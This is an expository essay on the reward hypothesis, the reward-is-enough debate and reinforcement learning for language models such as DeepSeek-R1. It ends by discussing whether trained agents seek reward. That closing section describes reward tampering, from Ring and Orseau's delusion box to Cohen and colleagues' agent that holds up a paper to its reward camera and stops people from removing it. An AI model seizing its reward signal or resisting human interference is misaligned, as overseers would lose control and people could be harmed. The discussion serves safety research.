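Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found goals that no Markov reward can express, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. The simplest needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a café's music player alternates between morning and afternoon, and can play jazz or folk in each. The owner wants the two genres played at different times of day, in either order. This makes two policies acceptable, jazz then folk and folk then jazz, and rules out playing jazz all day or folk all day.

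The music has no effect on the time of day, so mornings have the same total weight under every policy, after any discounting, and so do afternoons. Call these weights M and A. If r is the reward, the values of the four policies are

V(jazz, folk) = M × r(morning, jazz) + A × r(afternoon, folk)

V(folk, jazz) = M × r(morning, folk) + A × r(afternoon, jazz)

V(jazz, jazz) = M × r(morning, jazz) + A × r(afternoon, jazz)

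V(folk, folk) = M × r(morning, folk) + A × r(afternoon, folk).

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives the same four terms as adding the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the sums are equal whatever rewards the owner chooses. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher too, so no Markov reward can rank them as the owner wants.

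This proof relies on the music having no effect on the time of day, but Abel and colleagues show that the task is impossible to express as a reward even if it does. Any policy that isn't optimal has some state where changing its action gives a policy at least as good. If folk then jazz isn't optimal, changing its music in one state produces the same music all day, so an unacceptable policy is at least as good. The same is true of jazz then folk. If both are optimal, both kinds of music are equally good at both times, and all four policies tie.

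The café task violates the fifth axiom. The owner prefers folk after a morning of jazz and jazz after a morning of folk, so the earlier experience reverses the later preference. Abel and colleagues describe a similar task in which a robot on a grid may move in any of four directions as long as it always moves in the same one. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

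Tasks that no reward can express are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues checked 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion with a suitable reward tended to fall as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their method finds a reward whenever one exists and reports when none does, and its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

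The café owner could still get a good result by giving a reward of 1 for jazz in the morning and 1 for folk in the afternoon. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can always make one chosen policy the best, provided that the policy has a fixed action for each state. But the owner's reward gives folk then jazz a score of 0, although the owner likes it as much as jazz then folk, while playing either kind of music all day scores 1. Skalse and Abate think the whole ranking matters because a learner seldom finds the best policy in a complicated task. A music player that never learned to play jazz then folk would score higher by playing one kind of music all day, which the owner dislikes, than by playing folk then jazz.

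### What memory can repair

The café's problem disappears if the state includes what the player chose in the morning. The owner can then give a reward of 1 each afternoon that the music changes. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others gives a simple way to construct states for such tasks. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto require the state to include everything about the past that affects the future, so a defender of the reward hypothesis can argue that the café owner described the state badly.

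This is a good defence, but it makes the hypothesis less informative. If the state may contain the entire past, the hypothesis holds for any goal that satisfies the four axioms of utility, because the fifth axiom no longer excludes anything. Learning also becomes much harder. Thirty choices between jazz and folk have more than a billion possible histories, and an agent that treated each one as a new state would almost never meet the same state twice. Abel and colleagues left out rewards based on the whole history partly for this reason. A designer therefore has to find a short summary of the past that contains what the goal depends on.

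Memory also helps with many goals that involve risk. Skalse and Abate describe preferring a reliable 5 to a gamble that pays 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. The first unit then adds 1 to utility and the second only about 0.41. A Markov reward cannot reproduce this in general, because the value of the next unit depends on how many the agent already has. If the state includes the running total, the reward can be the increase in that total's square root.

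Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variation in the total enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first reward.

Some attitudes to risk violate independence, and memory cannot fix this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. By independence, this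 should not change what anyone prefers, so no utility function fits both preferences.

Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, since people may have an orderly goal and pursue it badly. This answer is fair if the people in Allais's example made a mistake. But if they thought it over and still wanted to pay extra for certainty, then certainty is part of their goal, and a reward leaves it out.

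### Several aims at once

Designers usually want more than one thing. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them.

Suppose a drone has ten parcels to deliver to two villages, East and West, and the relief agency wants the village that gets fewer parcels to get as many as possible. If a parcel for East is worth e and one for West is worth w, an even split scores 5e + 5w. That is more than the 10e for sending everything to East only if w is greater than e, and more than the 10w for sending everything to West only if e is greater than w, so no values of e and w make the even split score higher than both.

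A drone that keeps count can do better, because its designer can reward it whenever the smaller total rises. But Skalse and Abate's version of this goal uses each village's expected total. If the drone tosses a coin and sends all ten parcels to the winner, each village can expect five, so the toss is as good as an even split by this standard. The reward for the smaller total would be zero, because one village always gets nothing. Even with memory, then, a single reward can't express a preference for fair chances, only for fair results.

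Limits on an average cause similar trouble. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize profit while using no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A earns 5 and uses 10. Route B earns 8 but uses 14, which is over the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose that half of all trips have to take a short route that earns 2 and uses 4. If the other half take A, the averages are 3.5 for profit and 7 for energy. If they take B, the averages are 5 and 9. Both options are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on an average can violate independence, and conclude that such limits do not always fit their notion of a goal.

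A taxi firm with an energy budget could reasonably argue that it has a goal, and that a notion of goals that excludes it is too narrow. In practice, designers often add a penalty for energy use to the reward and adjust it until average use falls within the budget. This can work well, but the penalty is right only for a particular mix of trips. If the mix changed, the penalty would need adjusting again, even though the budget had stayed the same.

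A weighted sum cannot express an absolute priority either. A firm might insist that saving time never justifies any additional danger to passengers. With any finite weight on safety, saving a minute would justify a small enough increase in danger. The firm's priority violates continuity, because no gamble between a safe outcome and a dangerous one is exactly as good as a safe outcome that takes a minute longer.

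Skalse and Abate also prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer with a complete map of a building could penalise a robot for entering any room with no way back, but without the map, the designer cannot tell which rooms those are. Abel and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where an agent will operate before choosing its reward, which is a problem for anyone who wants a general agent.

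### One reward or several

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that make up intelligence. In response, *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Peter Vamplew and colleagues, 2022) objects to the assumption that this reward could be a single number and argues that researchers should give agents several separate rewards.

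Vamplew and colleagues base part of their case on animals, which have distinct needs such as food, water and avoiding injury. Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, but no animal receives continuous feedback on its reproductive success. Instead, it has separate drives whose importance changes with its condition. The researchers think an artificial agent would benefit from a similar arrangement. An agent that has learned separately how its actions affect each aim can adjust quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has learned to predict only the combined total has to learn again.

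They also argue that separate rewards are safer. An agent that maximises one number will accept a serious loss on one aim if it gains enough on another. With separate rewards, a designer can set a limit on harm that no amount of profit can override, and people can see which trade-offs the agent is making.

Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of aims, as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate's theorem confirms the claim about weighted combinations and shows that other ways of combining aims need at least a richer state. The animal evidence is a weaker objection to Silver and colleagues' view than it seems. Klopf explained the same animals with one signal, and if thirst is part of the state, a single reward can make water worth more to a thirsty animal. We could not tell from the animal's behaviour alone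 whether its brain used one signal or several.

The argument about changing priorities is stronger because it concerns what the agent learns along the way, so it would hold even if a single reward could express every goal. Separate rewards make it easier to set safety limits, but somebody still has to choose the limits and the rule for combining the rewards. A limit on injuries won't prevent pollution if nobody included pollution among the aims.

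### The three dogmas

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan group the reward hypothesis with two other assumptions that they think have shaped the field. First, researchers concentrate on modelling environments and neglect the agent. They have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action, but they have no standard model of an agent. Second, researchers tend to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning.

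Abel and colleagues want to drop both assumptions but keep the reward hypothesis in a qualified form. They admit that "dogma" is an unfair name for it, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it led to many of the field's best results. They advise researchers to know what a reward excludes before using one, and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical formulas.

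Their main example of what a reward excludes involves completeness. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. Happiness and justice may be similarly incomparable, and so may a walk on the beach and a good breakfast. A designer who writes a reward has to value such things on the same scale, as the designer of the can-collecting robot did with cans and rescues.

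Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If a walk and a breakfast were exactly equal, adding a penny to one would settle the choice, but if they are incomparable, the penny makes no difference. A defender could reply that a machine has to do something, so it will treat one option as at least as good as the other. However, a designer might want the machine to notice when options are incomparable and leave the choice to a person, and a single number cannot represent the difference between incomparable options and ties.

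Treating learning as a search for a solution is closely connected with reward. Once a designer specifies a finite Markov decision process and its reward, at least one policy is optimal, and an agent that finds one has nothing left to learn. Abel and colleagues want researchers to study agents that keep adapting, which is close to what Wang means by intelligence. They acknowledge that this leaves open how to evaluate such an agent, because nobody can measure its distance from an optimal policy if there is none.

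*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that Abel and colleagues recommend adaptation without drawing on the long history of evolutionary algorithms, which could give the term a more specific meaning. They probably left this work out because researchers usually think of evolution as happening across generations and reinforcement learning as happening within one lifetime. The 2025 paper uses ideas from open-ended evolution and thermodynamic theories of the origin of life to reconsider all three assumptions. The reward hypothesis, as Bowling and colleagues interpret it, is hard to apply to evolution because their axioms concern a designer's preferences, and organisms acquired their goals without a designer.

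## The hypothesis that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

In *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They call this the reward-is-enough hypothesis and illustrate it with a squirrel. To satisfy its hunger, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, pick them up, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Unlike the reward hypothesis, the reward-is-enough hypothesis takes a single reward as given and concerns the abilities an agent would need to maximise it.

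### From one reward to many abilities

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some environments, including the natural world, are so complex that an agent needs many abilities to get much reward.
2. An agent that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities, even if nobody asked for them.
3. Almost any reward will do, because different rewards in the same environment demand similar abilities.

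Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects, to show how little the choice of reward matters. The agent could begin by picking up nearby pebbles, but to collect as many as possible, it would have to find beaches, understand how tides move pebbles and persuade people to help. It might eventually start a company or invent a machine for making more pebbles. A designer could also produce an ability by rewarding it directly, for example by giving a point for each grammatical sentence, but the hypothesis makes the much stronger claim that the pebble collector would learn to talk because talking gets it more pebbles.

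"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, as its main real example. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the end of each game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics, endgames and the shapes that stones form as separate problems, and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them all together and discovered new openings. In chess, the same method produced different skills, such as judging how freely the pieces can move.

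The hypothesis depends on the agent maximising its reward, since an agent content to collect a few pebbles a day would need few abilities. It also depends on the agent's body. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. If reproductive success is the reward, as Silver and colleagues suggest it was for natural intelligence, most of the organisms that did best have no brain. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that thinking would gain a plant little because it cannot run or grasp. That seems right, but it means that a rich environment is not sufficient, because the agent must also be able to sense and do enough for intelligence to be useful.

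### One world instead of all of them

Silver and colleagues need only one environment, provided that it is complex enough, whereas Legg and Hutter scored an agent across every computable environment. For example, an animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day, get injured or face a drought, so it has to handle unfamiliar situations within that one environment.

The hypothesis avoids the problem of choosing a reference machine, because nobody has to decide how much each environment counts. It also means an agent can lose reward by thinking slowly. In Legg and Hutter's framework the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, whereas here a lion keeps attacking while the agent decides whether to run. But the hypothesis only proposes an explanation of where intelligence comes from. Unlike Legg and Hutter's definition, it gives no common scale for ranking agents such as bats and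 whales, which maximise different rewards in different environments and develop different abilities.

AlphaZero is weak evidence that one complex world produces general intelligence, because each game was a small, separate world and DeepMind trained a different network for each. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel raised a similar point about a later DeepMind program, and Sutton answered that nobody had tried to build one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in a single world, in which chess and video games are different situations. He also admitted that no existing method was good at applying what it learns in one situation to another.

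### An explanation and a prediction

*Reward is enough* makes two claims that need different evidence. The hypothesis is that an agent's abilities serve to maximise reward, and it would hold even if a programmer had written the agent's every rule by hand. Silver and colleagues add the conjecture that a powerful enough agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment will in practice develop general intelligence. Only this conjecture gives researchers a method to pursue. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience the agent would need, and they accept that somebody could construct environments in which learning would fail.

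In *Building artificial intelligence*, published by TechTalks, Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. Roitblat compares them to a character in a Molière play who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

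The hypothesis would be true by definition if "intelligence" meant only getting reward, but it also claims that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would need language, memory and perception, which are defined without reference to reward. It is harder to say what would count against the hypothesis. If an agent gathered a vast number of pebbles without language, a defender could say that its environment was too simple. McGill University course slides on *Reward is enough* call the paper a thought experiment and add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough. Researchers can test the hypothesis by trying to build an agent that becomes intelligent by maximising reward, but if they fail they can always blame the agent or its environment, so the hypothesis is closer to a way of looking at intelligence than to a testable theory.

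### Behaviourism and economic man

Both critics think scholars have tried this before. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained people's behaviour, including their speech, by the rewards that had followed similar behaviour in the past. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that Skinner could propose such a reward for any behaviour. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", "hideous" or "let's get some lunch", and Skinner would have to assume a different past reward for each remark, without evidence.

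Silver and colleagues say their view differs from behaviourism because a reinforcement learning agent can construct an internal state. Glukhov replies that even the most radical behaviourists allowed for internal states. Whoever is right about the history, internal states do not answer Chomsky's objection. It can be answered for machines because people write down the reward. Nobody has to guess what AlphaZero's reward was, whereas a biologist who says that a squirrel maximises fullness is guessing at the squirrel's reward.

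Glukhov also compares the hypothesis to economic man, the model of a person who maximises wealth. A typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, and a typical criminal would earn more from honest work, yet people still innovate and steal. These cases show that people do not maximise money, but Silver and colleagues never claimed that they do. Including fulfilment or status in the reward would account for both cases, but it would require the kind of guesswork that Chomsky complained about.

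*Reward is enough* gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect it to recognise dirty dishes, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to make less of it. Glukhov objects that it could keep the kitchen even cleaner by getting rid of the children. That is a reason not to give a robot this reward, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because such a robot would not be stupid. His next objection, to learning by trial and error, is stronger. A robot can discover for itself that breaking glasses is bad only by breaking some, and some mistakes are too serious to let it make even once, so its designer has to supply knowledge of those in advance.

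### What the environment and the learner contribute

Roitblat also argues that reward selects among behaviours but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board and a method of searching through possible moves, and had it play against itself. It therefore did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Roitblat sees no evidence that AlphaZero could learn even Monopoly.

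Selection can create more than this suggests. The rules gave AlphaZero its individual moves, but nobody gave it the strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Silver and colleagues also expect agents to need some innate knowledge, as a newborn gazelle does when a lion appears, and they say that the environment and the learning algorithm affect which abilities emerge. "Enough" means that an agent needs no other goal, so the hypothesis can be true even if reward explains only part of AlphaZero's success.

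Roitblat's objection applies more strongly to the conjecture, because an agent can only reinforce what it has tried. If the first reward comes after a thousand correct steps, an agent that acts at random will almost never reach it and so will have nothing to learn from. Something other than reward has to make the agent succeed occasionally.

### One reward for a whole brain

Natural selection produced human intelligence, so if reproductive success counts as a reward, maximising a single reward has produced intelligence at least once, though over an immense number of generations. A single reward may not be enough for an animal that has to learn within its own lifetime. A young songbird, for example, must learn its song and also decide how long to practise. The part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward as the song improves, but the part that controls how it spends the day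 should get the most reward from practice while the song is still bad. Sending both parts the same signal would therefore train one of them wrongly.

Another difficulty is that an animal whose visual system learned only to increase reward might learn not to see predators, if the sight of them was unpleasant. The animal needs to see accurately, and the useful signal for learning to do that is whether its predictions came true.

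A defender can reply that the whole brain still serves one goal and has found a good way to divide the work. Silver and colleagues allow for this, since they expect agents to learn from predicting what they will observe as well as from reward. Sutton was more explicit, telling Patel that an agent's model of the world is "not learned from reward" but from doing things and seeing what happens. This reply keeps the claim that intelligence serves to maximise reward, but gives reward a much smaller part in how an agent learns.

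### What language models learned without reward

Language models had already made progress by predicting text in 2021, but Silver and colleagues argued that prediction might not be enough by itself. People use language to get things done, as a salesperson does when adapting a pitch to a customer, and no collection of text can cover every situation speakers will face. Prediction also provides no principle for choosing actions. Silver and colleagues thought a system trained to imitate people might be limited to what people already do.

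Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledged that a single language model trained by imitation could write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose medical issues and summarise legal documents. Agents that had learned from reward in simulations, by contrast, had mastered particular games and tasks but had not progressed to open-ended problems in the real world.

The hypothesis holds only that reward can produce these abilities, so this does not refute it. But it shows that the argument from rich environments applies equally to prediction, and so does not single out reward as the one simple objective that produces many abilities. Text describes so much of the world that a system must learn arithmetic, law and some psychology to predict it well, although none of these is part of its training objective.

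Patel suggested to Sutton that predicting the next word is a very short-term form of reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses and finds out whether it was right. But the model's guess doesn't affect which word comes next in the training text. Silver and colleagues considered such effects essential, because an agent's actions determine what it can observe and learn from.

### A reward for correct answers

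Developers then used reward to further train models that had learned by prediction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually clear test of this approach. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on text, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and it wrote out its reasoning followed by an answer. It received one reward for a correct answer, which a program could check, and another for using the required format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

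For each problem, the model made 16 attempts. The training method gave each attempt a score,

A = (r − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards,

where r is that attempt's reward. It then made attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose that all 16 have the right format, so only correctness matters, and that four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

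If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will succeed at least once in about 15% of groups of 16, which is enough for it to start improving. A network that had never been trained on any text would almost never succeed. Pretraining thus supplied a stock of behaviour for reward to select from, which Roitblat said reward could not supply.

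The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Its responses grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The researchers had not rewarded these habits directly, so they are a small example of abilities that arise because they help to earn a reward. The habits may not have been new, however, since the pretraining text presumably included many examples of people checking their own work.

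The improvement was also uneven. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it remained limited at writing and answering general questions. To produce the more rounded DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and rewards from models that estimated what people would find helpful and harmless. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit their flaws. The pebble-collector argument implies that almost any reward should produce broad abilities, but R1-Zero's narrow reward mostly produced narrow ones, perhaps because a set of exam problems is not a rich environment.

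### New abilities or more reliable ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) questions whether this kind of training adds any abilities. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better than the originals when k was small, but worse when k was large.

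An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 200 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training made the model far more reliable on problem A but eliminated the rare approach that solved problem B. The study concludes that the original models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that the trained models' abilities were "bounded by the base model". Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did add new ways of reasoning.

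One success in 200 attempts is a generous standard for having an ability. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so somebody who guessed blindly 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one. A program that plays Go at random could also, with enough attempts, produce any game that AlphaZero has played, but nobody would say that it had AlphaZero's ability. Learning a skill can consist mostly of making a rare success common. The study's result still matters for the conjecture, because it suggests that reinforcement learning of this kind narrows what a model tries when it should be exploring.

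By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum. Such disagreements are hard to settle with commercial models because outsiders rarely know what data the models were pretrained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University controlled each stage of training to separate its effects. Their models could generalise to rare kinds of context only after a little exposure to them in pretraining. Adding a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, with the same amount of computing.

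*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) moves some of the reinforcement learning into that middle stage, where the model learns to reason about ordinary text, because reinforcement learning at the end may be limited by the foundations laid earlier. Together, these results suggest that pretraining provides knowledge and occasional successes, and that reward makes those successes reliable. Whether reward also gives a model new abilities seems to depend on the problems it practises on and what it learned beforehand. These results are not evidence that an agent can become generally intelligent from reward alone.

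### The era of experience

In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that models had used up, or would soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve them, and that this data could not contain discoveries nobody had made yet. They expected future agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs.

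The agents they describe would learn over months or years, whereas a chatbot typically starts afresh with each conversation. They would operate computers and laboratory equipment, and might reason in ways that do not resemble human language. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it, rather than from an expert's rating of the recipe before anyone had baked it. An agent trained on such ratings would never discover a recipe that experts underrate, because experts can reward only what they already believe to be good.

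"Reward is enough" (2021) suggested that even a reward for collecting pebbles could be enough to produce intelligence. Silver and Sutton have since acknowledged that people do not seem able to direct an agent with one fixed reward towards whatever they want. They suggest that a neural network could calculate the reward from measurements and the user's wishes. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the mixture if the user was dissatisfied. The agent would still maximise a single number, but people's feedback would determine what that number measured.

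AlphaProof could practise on such a scale because a computer can check a proof quickly. Most of the rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* would take much longer to arrive. A language tutor rewarded by exam results might wait months for each one. An agent rewarded for lowering carbon dioxide levels could wait decades, and its effect might still be unclear. To address this, Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent should learn a model of the world and use it to predict the consequences of its actions. That may work, but much of the learning would again come from prediction.

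### Whether a language model has a goal

Sutton doubts that a language model is the right place to start. He infers from McCarthy's goal-based definition that a system without goals is not intelligent. He told Patel that predicting the next word is "not a goal", because it does not change the world. He argued that without a goal, no reply is better than any other, so a model cannot learn from its conversations which replies were right.

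Patel objected that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but thought mathematics was a special case, because an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do. His concession also applies to coding, where developers can reward a model for writing code that passes tests and so define some outputs as better than others. Sutton's argument works against a model that has only learned to predict text, but whether a model trained on reward comes to want the reward is a separate question.

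His other complaint is that language models stop learning. Once a developer releases a model, its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay the same however many people use it. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no amount of training can prepare the agent for everything, so it has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for instance, becomes useful by learning how a particular company works and what its clients like. According to the interview's summary, Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

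A model can adapt without changing its weights, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and kept notes on them. Javed, Sutton's former student, accepts that new context changes what a model does, and mentions a coding assistant whose developer updates its weights using data from many users. He wants, however, a system that one person could teach something specific. Notes would be enough for learning a client's preferences, but it is less clear that they could replace the practice people use to learn a new skill.

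Sutton also denies that imitation is a basic form of learning. Nobody can show an infant how to move its muscles, and he thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied with the example of Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called this a small addition to trial and error. Squirrels are a poor guide to how much imitation adds. Systems that began by imitating human writing have proved many theorems, while squirrels have proved none, despite having a reward, a rich environment and millions of years of evolution.

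Sutton's confidence comes partly from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods, such as search and learning, that improve with more computing. He considers language models an example of both kinds of method, because they use enormous amounts of computing but depend on a finite supply of human text.

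Sutton and Silver have each founded a company to pursue the alternative. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Silver's company is worth $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. If either company built a general agent that owed little to human text, that would be the first direct evidence for the 2021 conjecture.

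## Whether systems trained on reward come to seek reward

AIXI is a reward maximiser by definition. People often use the same term for any system that learns from reward, but for a language model such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero it may describe only the training, because a training procedure can raise a model's reward without making the model seek reward.

### An observation or an adjustment

Legg and Hutter make reward part of what the agent perceives. AIXI therefore sees each reward and plans how to get more.

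DeepSeek-R1-Zero never saw its rewards, which the training procedure used only to adjust the model's weights. The basic form of this adjustment is the policy gradient, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives for language models as

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)].

Here θ is the weights, J the expected reward, x a prompt, y the model's response and r the reward. ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. In practice, the procedure samples a response, finds the change to the weights that would make that response more likely, and multiplies that change by the reward.

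A program for the Two Coins Game can be small enough to follow by hand. One such program guesses either one head or two, and its only weight, θ, sets the probability of guessing two heads at 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, which makes the probability 50%. The program guesses two heads and wins a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the formula adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to θ, which raises the probability to 62%. The program then guesses two heads again and loses, so the reward is 0 and θ stays the same. Another win with two heads raises the probability to 71%. A win with one head would have lowered θ, but the coins are biased so that guessing two heads wins twice as often, and θ therefore tends to rise.

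The finished program is a single number that encodes a tendency to guess two. It has no input for reward and doesn't predict future winnings, and it would keep guessing two if the payouts ended. A large network could encode much more, possibly including a representation of reward, but the update doesn't require one. Q-learning is closer to AIXI because it predicts reward, though the basic version has no model of where the reward comes from.

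The update also works the same way whatever the reward represents. *Probe with Participation Trophies* examines training with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Such training still favours whichever responses happen to receive more reward.

A language model writes its response one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and the training update applies to every token. If the model speculated about how a grader would check its work before it gave a correct answer, the reward makes that speculation more likely too. A model can learn from reward without any concept of it, but once it has started thinking about reward, the same update can strengthen that habit.

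Training can also produce a goal that nobody intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than seek the coin. "Reward maximiser" is a poor description of this agent, because it would run past the coin if the coin were moved. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences, tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise.

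### Why a true maximiser would seize the signal

Legg and Hutter concede that their framework becomes meaningless if an agent has full control of its reward. The agent could give itself the maximum reward in every round and ignore the tester's task. Getting that control might take great intelligence, but the agent's score would no longer depend on the task.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box" that lets them rewrite their own observations, including their reward. They argued that an agent that maximises reward would use the box, and so would one that tries to predict its observations, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not, because it would learn nothing about the world from the box. If the environment can also alter the agent's code,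 the reward maximiser behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it needs only to keep its code intact and the box running.

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument to advanced agents that have to learn what their reward depends on. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), they describe a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether the reward follows the number on the box or whatever the camera sees. It can find out by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from removing it.

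Their conclusion that such an agent would intervene, probably with catastrophic results, depends on six premises, which in simplified form are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
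4. It expects the experiment to cost little, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, including people, when winning is possible.

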